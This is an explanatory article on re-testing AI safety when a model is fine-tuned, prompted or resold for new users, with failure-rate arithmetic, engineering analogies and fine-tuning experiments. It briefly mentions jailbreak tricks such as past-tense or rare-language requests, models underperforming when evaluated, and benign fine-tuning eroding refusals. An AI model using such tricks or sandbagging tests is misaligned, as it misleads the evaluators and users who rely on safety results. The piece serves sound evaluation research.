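# Re-evaluating safety when an AI model is repurposed for a new market

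## What repurposing is and what safety evaluations measure

Repurposing an AI model means using it for a purpose, or offering it to a group of users, that its developer did not build or test it for. Some companies train the model further first, while others change only its name. In a typical case, a developer releases a general chat model along with the results of its own safety tests. A second company trains the model further on medical texts, instructs it to advise patients, and sells it under a new brand. A clinic then buys the product and puts it on its website, where patients describe their symptoms to it. The developer's tests covered only the general model, and possibly nobody has tested the medical version that patients are using.

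Such chains exist mostly because of cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reports that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting one through further training typically costs less than 1% of the original training, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The big developers also lack the staff and sector knowledge to make every specialised product themselves.

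### From the developer to the end user

In the clinic example, the firm that trained the chat model is the original developer and the medical company is the adapting company. Williams and colleagues count Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the original developers, and give Meditron, a medical model, as an example of an adaptation. Adapting companies often get models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Teichmann (2026) distinguishes four roles: model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build the model into a product) and deployers (who use the product). The medical company in the example is both fine-tuner and integrator, and the clinic is the deployer. EU law attaches different duties to these roles.

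A great many companies adapt AI models. Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 900,000 in early 2025, and many of these are apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 in 2023, though some of those clients will not have modified the models.

The patient uses more than a model. A model is a trained network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A system, or product, combines one or more models with an interface, web access, filters and other software. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a product that contains several models.

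Safeguards, meaning everything that limits harmful output, are found both in the model's weights and around the model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights. Around the model, they add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and in some settings human review of outputs. A company that downloads the weights gets the refusal training but none of these added safeguards. A company that rents access over the internet may get some of the developer's filters, but it normally writes its own system prompt.

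A model's safety can depend a good deal on its system prompt. When Anthropic tested its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it found that their answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that parts of child safety had room for improvement. It largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. The later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its answers. A clinic or toy maker that builds on the same model has to write equivalent instructions itself, and may not know that it needs to.

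### The ways of repurposing a model

Fine-tuning, the most extensive form of repurposing, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually specialised set of examples, such as radiology images or good answers to patients' questions. This training adjusts the weights, so the result is a different model from the one the developer tested. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the company ends up with a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoids creating a second full-size model by keeping the original weights fixed. Beside a d × k weight matrix W₀, it adds two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r is very small, and trains only these. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the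 original and diverges from it as training proceeds.

For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a company must store for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A firm can keep a separate adapter of this size for each of a hundred customers and swap them in and out of one running model. The method remains a standard way to specialise a model for a single industry; *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes it for industrial 3D printing. Even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on harmless examples, and the resulting models refused less.

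A company can also repurpose a model without changing its weights. The simplest way is to write a new system prompt ("you are a nurse on a clinic's advice line"). The company can also add document retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model answers from them. The risk can then come entirely from the documents. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a factory maintenance assistant that endangers workers because it retrieves outdated manuals. A company can also turn a chat model into an agent that carries out tasks by giving it a web browser, a search engine or control of other software. Additions like these can make a model more capable even though its weights stay the same. Williams and colleagues cite a study of such enhancements,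 some with fine-tuning and some without, in which most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

In a pure rebranding, the company changes only the name and the marketing, not the weights or the software. A company can also bring an unchanged model to new users, for example by selling schools, hospitals or an army an assistant that office workers have used for a year. Children, patients and soldiers ask different things, believe different things and are harmed in different ways. The Kumma teddy bear, a talking toy that ran on a general chat model, is an example of this kind of repurposing. Williams and colleagues study modification, so their definition of a downstream developer excludes companies that use a model as it is. That definition is less helpful for safety testing, because a test result can lose its relevance when only the audience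 changes.

Developers also repurpose their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, its specialised tool for programmers. They have the original test results, the weights and the staff to test again, which outside companies usually lack, but the product is still new.

Hacker and Holweg rank the technical methods by how much they change the model. Prompts rank lowest, followed by settings such as the randomness of the output, document retrieval, custom chatbots that combine prompts with retrieval, fine-tuning, and finally distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The ranking does not measure how much the use has changed, so an unmodified chat model inside a children's toy would rank lowest. Hacker and Holweg recognise this difference elsewhere, when they contrast a model that writes a funny birthday poem with the same technology giving mental health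 advice.

### The kinds of safety evaluation

"The model passed its safety tests" can mean several different things, because the main kinds of test differ in what testers are trying to find out, whether they examine the model or the product, and who does the testing.

| Kind of test | Question | Model or product | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Could it give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon? | Mostly the model, sometimes with safeguards off | Original developer, government institutes, specialist evaluators |
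| Harmful-request test | How often does it comply with requests it should refuse? | Mostly the model, sometimes the product too | Original developer, academic researchers |
| Test of resistance to manipulation | Can a determined user get round the safeguards? | Both | Original developer, hired or independent attackers |
| Bias test | Does it treat or portray groups of people differently? | Mostly the model | Outside researchers, and developers in less detail |
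| Domain safety test | Does it make the mistakes that hurt people in this field? | Adapted model or product | Adapting company, or researchers from the field |
| Whole-product test | What happens when people use it with all its safeguards in place? | Product | Whoever sells or deploys it |

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. Developers base release decisions partly on these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards are added to the product and do not remove the capability from the model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking ability as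 Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since models in experiments have sometimes performed below their ability when evaluated.

To test for ordinary misuse, testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories that range from insults and fake news to terrorism and unqualified medical advice. A second language model, fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled answers, classifies each response by whether it substantially helps with the request, and the score is the share of requests fulfilled. MedSafetyBench does something similar with harmful medical requests. Developers also run their own versions. Anthropic tests single requests, longer conversations and harmless requests,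 which show whether the model refuses too much. The only correct response to a harmful request in these tests is a refusal, so they cannot detect a wrong answer to a legitimate question, which is the more likely danger in a clinic.

A fixed list is also a poor test of how a model handles a user who keeps trying. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model and adapt their approach to it. Simple tricks have worked, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data, and one public exercise collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, because results depend on who attacks, for how long and with what access. Results also depend on which safeguards are running. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards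 of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was extremely difficult, though not impossible. That finding covers the models with those safeguards in place, so it can apply to another product only if that product keeps them.

Bias tests look for stereotypes in a model's output or for worse performance with some groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with their models against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on bias and six related topics such as privacy and harmful content. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result), developers' reports on their own models, whether published with the model or later, averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic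 but gave a developer's report zero for every topic it left out. Their interviews also suggest that some of the gap is real, though. One person at a commercial developer said of bias that "it's not a priority right now". Even a thorough test of the original model would miss bias that the adapting company introduces. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants using the insurer's own past data and reproduces the discrimination in it.

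Testers design domain safety tests around the harms that can occur in one field. In medicine, a tester might write cases in which a patient mentions heart attack symptoms in passing, and check whether the assistant tells the patient to go to hospital. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Original developers run some domain tests, but they can't run them for every market that someone else may enter. Anthropic's June 2026 programme covered child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders, all areas where people already use general chatbots.

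Whole-product tests cover the adapted model together with its system prompt, documents, filters and users. Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the model under general conditions and the adapting company test the result in its intended setting. According to Reuel and colleagues, original developers often lack the necessary knowledge of the setting, which is a reason for such a split. Williams and colleagues point out that the adapting company, in turn, may know little about how the developer made the model and so may weaken a safeguard without noticing.

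In practice, the adapting company often has little information about a model's safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all had a model card, the standard information sheet, but only 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses. Many of the safety passages were general disclaimers that didn't describe the tests or the conditions under which the model failed. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

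Suppose the medical company does find a full set of results, and the chat model passed every test. How much evidence does passing each kind of test provide about the assistant on the clinic's website?

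## When a test result from one use is evidence about another

The chat model's test results describe one model with certain safeguards running. They also depend on which requests the testers sent, what users they had in mind and what they counted as harm. Carry-over means using such a result as evidence about the clinic's assistant, and it rests on an assumption that whatever has changed since the test doesn't matter. A result transfers as it stands only if five things have stayed the same:

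- the model: nobody has altered the weights, and the company that hosts the model hasn't swapped in a newer version;
- the safeguards: the system prompt, filters and monitoring from the test also run in the product;
- the mix of requests: people ask about the same things in roughly the same proportions;
- the users: they phrase requests much as the testers did, trust the answers about as much, and can cope about as well with a wrong one;
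- the standard of harm: an answer that passed the test would still be acceptable in the product.

The standard of harm is easy to overlook. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is a fair reply from a general chatbot to someone with stomach pain, but it could be dangerous from a product that a clinic relies on to catch emergencies. Repurposing nearly always changes at least one item on the list, so the adapting company has to work out how that affects the result.

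### External validity and transportability

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which the testers ran it, which depends, for example, on using a large enough sample and questions the model didn't see during training. It has external validity if the result is also a good guide to behaviour outside that setting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's code for developers of the most capable models, defines the terms in roughly this way. It suggests that developers show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, and it recommends giving the model the same tools and software in tests that products are expected to give it. The code also lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but it gives little guidance on how to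 judge this, apart from a rule for comparing one model with another.

Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because a drug trial in one city may have perfect internal validity and still mislead doctors in another city where the patients are older. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formalized this problem under the name transportability. They ask when researchers may apply an effect measured by experiment in one population to a second population that they can only observe. Their method starts from a diagram of what causes what, marked where the two populations may differ. Researchers then use a set of rules to determine, before anyone collects data, whether the old experiment can yield the answer for the new population, which is impossible for some diagrams, and what else they would have to measure.

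In the simplest case, age is the only difference that matters between the trial's city and the new one. Researchers average the drug's effects across the trial's age groups, weighting each by that group's share of the new city's population. This works if people of the same age respond to the drug similarly in both cities.

Pearl and Bareinboim also criticise their field in a way that applies to AI documentation. Authors usually list "threats", the reasons a result might not generalise, but seldom state "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it would. They look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption clearly. The warning in a model card that "performance may vary in other settings" is a threat in this sense. The medical company cannot act on that warning, but it could check a list of conditions against its own product.

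### Recalculating a failure rate

The calculation for the drug trial also works for AI tests, with types of request in place of age groups:

overall failure rate = sum over request types of (share of requests) × (failure rate for that type)

A hypothetical chat model fails on 0.1% of everyday requests, 2% of health requests and 5% of requests that involve self-harm. The table gives its overall failure rate in general chat and in a health product that uses the same model.

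| Request type | Failure rate | Share in general chat | Adds to total | Share in health product | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.1% | 97% | 0.097% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Health | 2% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 75% | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All requests | | 100% | about 0.17% | 100% | about 1.8% |

The failure rate is ten times as high in the health product, although the model is unchanged. At 10,000 requests a day, that means about 177 failures instead of 17. If the developer had published only the overall rate of 0.17%, the medical company couldn't have used it to estimate failures in its own product, even though the figure was correct. With the three separate rates, the company could estimate its own total from a forecast of what patients will ask.

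Suppose the company fine-tunes the model and this doubles the failure rate on health requests to 4%. The total for the health product rises to about 3.3%. On the general chat mix, the same change would raise the total only from 0.17% to 0.22%. If the company reran a general test of 10,000 requests, it would expect 22 failures instead of 17. Chance alone moves such a count by about four in either direction, so the company would probably conclude that the fine-tuning had done no harm.

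The formula itself assumes that requests within a type are alike. Suppose that nine in ten of the health requests in the original test were routine, with a failure rate of 1%, and one in ten was urgent, with a failure rate of 11%. Their combined failure rate is the 2% in the table. If half of the clinic's health requests are urgent, the rate for health requests rises to 6%, and the total for the product is about 4.8% before any fine-tuning. Finer categories help, but each one needs enough test requests to give a usable rate. Even within a category, a frightened parent and a medical student may word their questions about the same drug differently enough to get different answers from the model.

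A total also gives every failure equal weight. A company that cares more about deaths than unhelpful replies needs to calculate a separate total for each kind of harm.

### Gaps in the old test, and clean results

If the old test contained no requests of some type, the formula can give only a range for the total. Suppose the developer never tested self-harm requests. The other two types contribute 1.52 percentage points to the health product's total, and self-harm requests, at 5% of the traffic, could add between 0 and 5 more. The true figure is therefore between about 1.5% and 6.5%. In general chat, the untested requests could add at most half a percentage point, and a developer might reasonably have accepted that uncertainty.

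A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1%, testers who sent 300 requests would still see no failures with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 requests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound at that confidence after n clean trials is 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety-critical industries may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million clean trials.

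The 1% bound also holds only for the mix of requests the testers sampled. If their 300 requests came from general chat, only seven or eight concerned health, and eight requests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31% on health requests. The model in the table would complete a 300-request test without a failure about 60% of the time on the general mix, but less than 1% of the time on the health product's mix.

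### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to call a model safe or unsafe without specifying where it will be used. They are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a fake website. The email may be an ordinary message with a deadline and a link. The harm is on the website, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They reason the same way about biological weapons, where most of what an attacker would ask is general biology. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

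The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The essay makes another exception for people's over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where it says studying models does make sense. Over-reliance is the most likely danger in the clinic, so the essay supports less scepticism about tests of models for medical use than its title suggests.

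Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the product, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The failure-rate formula supports this. The share of requests of each type and the standard of harm depend on the product. The failure rate for each type depends partly on the model, so it can carry over to a new use when the total failure rate can't. But the rate for each type also depends on the system prompt and filters used.

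Missing knowledge is the safety property most likely to belong to the model itself. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* starts from the idea that a model that never learned how to make a weapon can give little help with making one, even after someone has removed all its refusals. To test this, researchers removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data and then tried to put the knowledge back. According to the University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part, the model withstood fine-tuning on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and viral vectors, over 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Few companies would fine-tune a model that heavily on such material by accident.

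Anthropic got a similar result by another method. It trained a model to store its knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language in separate modules. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and the ability was about as hard to restore.

If a test finds such a gap in a model's knowledge, the result should therefore still hold after a good deal of fine-tuning. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Adding document retrieval may therefore invalidate the result even though it leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning the model on patient conversations probably won't.

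The finding also doesn't extend to models that have the knowledge but refuse to share it, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, similarly distinguishes hard limits on a model's capabilities from alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences. It lists the dual use of knowledge as an unsolved problem, since what helps an attacker often helps a doctor too. A vaccine company with a legitimate need for the removed virology knowledge would presumably also struggle to restore it.

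### How engineers reuse tested components

Engineers in other industries have reused parts, and the evidence that comes with them, for decades. They normally assess a whole system in its setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

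Car parts suppliers can't work like this, because they often don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, therefore allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes the procedure. The supplier writes down assumptions about the system around the part and the safety requirements that system will place on it, then builds and tests the part against those assumptions. The buyer receives the part with the evidence and the assumptions, and has to check each assumption against the actual vehicle. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists typical assumptions, such as timing limits and electrical characteristics, and describes the safety manual that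 explains how the buyer must install, configure and test the part.

Šljivo and colleagues propose pairing each assumption with a guarantee in a contract, which states that if a part's surroundings meet assumption A, the part will behave as guarantee G describes. If the evidence for G comes from a test, the test conditions become part of A. A buyer whose system doesn't meet A loses the guarantee and has to redesign the system around the part, modify the part or choose another one.

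A contract for the chat model might specify that the model will comply with fewer than 1% of the requests on a given list, provided that the product keeps the developer's system prompt and input filter, has no access to outside documents and serves adults who write in English. The medical company would then see that its document retrieval broke the contract. The survey by Chae and colleagues suggests that model cards rarely contain anything so specific. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires developers of the most capable models to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. However, that statement goes into a report to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires developers to publish at most a summary.

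McDermid and colleagues see AI evaluations as conceptually similar to the out-of-context element, but they warn that the approach is hard even for simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one at each wheel, one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. Covering all the layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose chat model has far more possible uses than a motor.

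ISO 26262 also allows the argument that a part is proven in use. The guideline to the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives a worked example of that argument, which includes an analysis of changes. The European rocket Ariane 5 shows why such an analysis matters.

### The loss of the first Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off its path about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

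One routine in that software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the value safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value overflowed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The routine was part of the software that aligns the unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a countdown halted at the last moment could restart quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need that feature, but engineers kept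 it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked.

Years before the first Ariane 5 launch failed, engineers had identified seven variables in the inertial reference unit's software that were at risk of overflow. They protected four but not the other three, including the one that overflowed on Ariane 5, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. This was correct for Ariane 4. The project partners later agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Testers did expose the unit to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but those tests couldn't reveal the overflow fault. In 1992 the project also decided to use simulated units in its full-system tests, partly because the real ones were already qualified.

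The Board saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification tests or by its use on Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. The European Space Agency promised in its statement on the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), to test the unit's electronics with real trajectories.

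The Ariane 4 flights had the same kind of gap as a chat-model test with no self-harm requests. They never produced a value above the limit, so any number of successful launches would have left the failure rate above it unknown. The problem with the identical backup can also arise in AI products. McDermid and colleagues point out that a safeguard built from the same underlying model as the product may share its weaknesses. A clinic that uses a second copy of its assistant to check the first one's answers may have this problem.

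Ariane's engineers had an advantage over a company that fine-tunes a model, because their software came to the new rocket essentially unchanged and anyone who read the code could see the limit. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether a developer could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, so that the original assessment would cover later versions too. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. A company therefore has to measure the new failure rates after fine-tuning.

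## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes safety results

Researchers measure how fine-tuning changes safety results by doing on a small scale what a company does when it adapts a model. They run a safety test on a released model, fine-tune the model on harmless examples and run the same test again. If nothing else has changed and the test gives consistent results, the fine-tuning explains any difference in the score. The training uses far less than one-third of the original training compute, the threshold at which EU guidance treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

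### Early results with harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that got a 5.

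| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each collection had its own system prompt, which is why the same model has slightly different starting rates. The prompt stayed the same within each row, so it can't have caused the increase. For Llama-2, the researchers followed the officially recommended training settings.

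After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than other types of request in both models. A company adapting a model therefore can't estimate its own failure rates by multiplying the developer's rate for every type of request by the same factor.

Both models are now old, and fine-tuning affected a slightly newer one much less. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with a suitable learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose by only about 3%.

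### How much the score moves by chance

Fraser and colleagues examined how steady such measurements are by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated each run five times with a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

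The drop in refusals after fine-tuning depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440, even though the data and settings were identical. A company that saw such a gap between two versions of its product might easily blame a change in its training data.

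Testing the same model twice also gave different scores, because a model's word choice is normally partly random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to ordinary use than zero, scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for abusive text about Asian students, one version of Llama produced a rebuke on one try and the abuse on another. A higher temperature raised the average harm rate for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral.

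A single test before fine-tuning and another after it can reveal a large change but not a difference of a few percentage points. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating runs and testing at every setting users can choose.

### Longer training and narrower tasks

Alpaca and Dolly teach no particular task, so training on them has no natural stopping point. A company usually has one, because it trains until the model does its job well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) built their experiment around such a stopping point in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used four open models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen models from Alibaba with 4 and 8 billion. They trained them on Alpaca and on four sets of questions with checkable answers: school maths problems, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science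 questions, and reading comprehension with yes/no answers.

For each combination, the researchers tried four LoRA settings (rank 16 or 64, with adapters on some or all layers) and saved the model after each of five epochs, producing 400 versions in total. Each version answered 1,840 unsafe questions from several public collections, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

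Harm rates generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models had returned, on average, to near their starting rates. The smallest Llama ended higher than it began, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which started at a high 27%, ended lower. Accuracy on the task was usually best at the end, so a company would most likely sell the last version. A test after a single epoch, like the one by Qi and colleagues, may measure a model's harm rate at its highest.

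The next table shows harm rates for the most accurate version of each model.

| Model | Original | Maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

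These results contradict the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. Apart from the two very high Qwen figures for multiple-choice science, which are unreliable, most changes are small and several are improvements. Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, saw a harm rate that kept rising or levelled off over five epochs. At least two design differences could matter here. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and smaller batches, so their models had probably changed much more by the fifth epoch. Vishnubhotla's group also counted harmful answers, whereas Fraser's counted fulfilled requests.

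A falling harm rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model has started refusing again. Qi and colleagues also found that extra epochs did not always raise the harm rate. They suspected that models trained too long on one dataset get worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery in their experiment is still unclear, so a company would be unwise to rely on such a recovery.

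Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned models on data closer to the clinic's. The starting models are known, whereas in tests of ready-made medical, legal and financial models they often aren't. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, failed to refuse 1.5% of 200 harmful requests. This rose to 11.8%, averaged over three seeds, after training on medical exam and research questions, compared with 2.2% after legal training and 4.3% after financial training. The medical version also lost about 13% of its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama 3.2 1B became slightly worse at refusing harmful requests after legal and financial training but improved on TruthfulQA, so neither test could have replaced the other.

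### When the automated judge is wrong

Researchers use software to score the answers because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. The two high Qwen figures show how this can go wrong. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to reply with a single letter, and many did the same on safety questions. Answering "A" to a request for help with a crime is useless but not dangerous. Llama Guard labelled many such answers unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like the conversations it was trained on. A version of Llama 8B trained on yes/no questions similarly answered "FALSE" when a user asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder.

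Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside harm. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a high value suggests incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the product's task. A test that checks for written refusals measures very little in a triage tool that can only choose between "emergency", "see a doctor" and "stay at home".

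Simpler judges also fail, as Paramkusham found when searching the answers for 24 phrases such as "I cannot" and counting the rest as failures to refuse. In the first version of the paper, Llama 3.2 1B appeared much less safe after legal training, with 70.2% of harmful requests unrefused. The corrected figure was 10.2%. The search had missed refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search phrase used a straight one.

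Even a judge that works as intended may measure something other than harm. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and found no refusal phrase in 87% of its answers to harmful requests. Yet GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of that model's answers at an average of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase can't have been seriously harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise found that models generally fulfilled requests more often than they gave harmful answers, and for the smallest Llama, one rate often rose when the other fell.

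The choice of questions also affects the result. After maths training, Llama 8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of 500 requests chosen for their plainly harmful intent. A company that adapts a model and compares its own score with the developer's published one therefore needs to use the same questions, judge and settings, and should read a sample of the answers.

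### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Most explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety assume that safety training changes less of the model than its test results suggest. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several versions. In the first, refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, because a model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, while one that starts helping usually continues. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples in which the assistant helps immediately could therefore change those first tokens without changing anything else. Qi and colleagues had already suspected that safety training makes only shallow changes, because so little further training undid it.

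Some researchers traced safety behaviour to small regions of the weights, which an update meant for something else could easily disturb. Related evidence comes from a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) write in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that earlier work showed a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. However, Paramkusham cites a finding that the safety-related directions in the weights can't be cleanly separated from those for general abilities. If that is right, a company can't simply freeze the safety part of a model and train the rest.

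A third idea, "elasticity", is that the huge amount of text in a model's first training outweighs the later safety training, so further training on almost anything lets the model revert to its earlier behavior.

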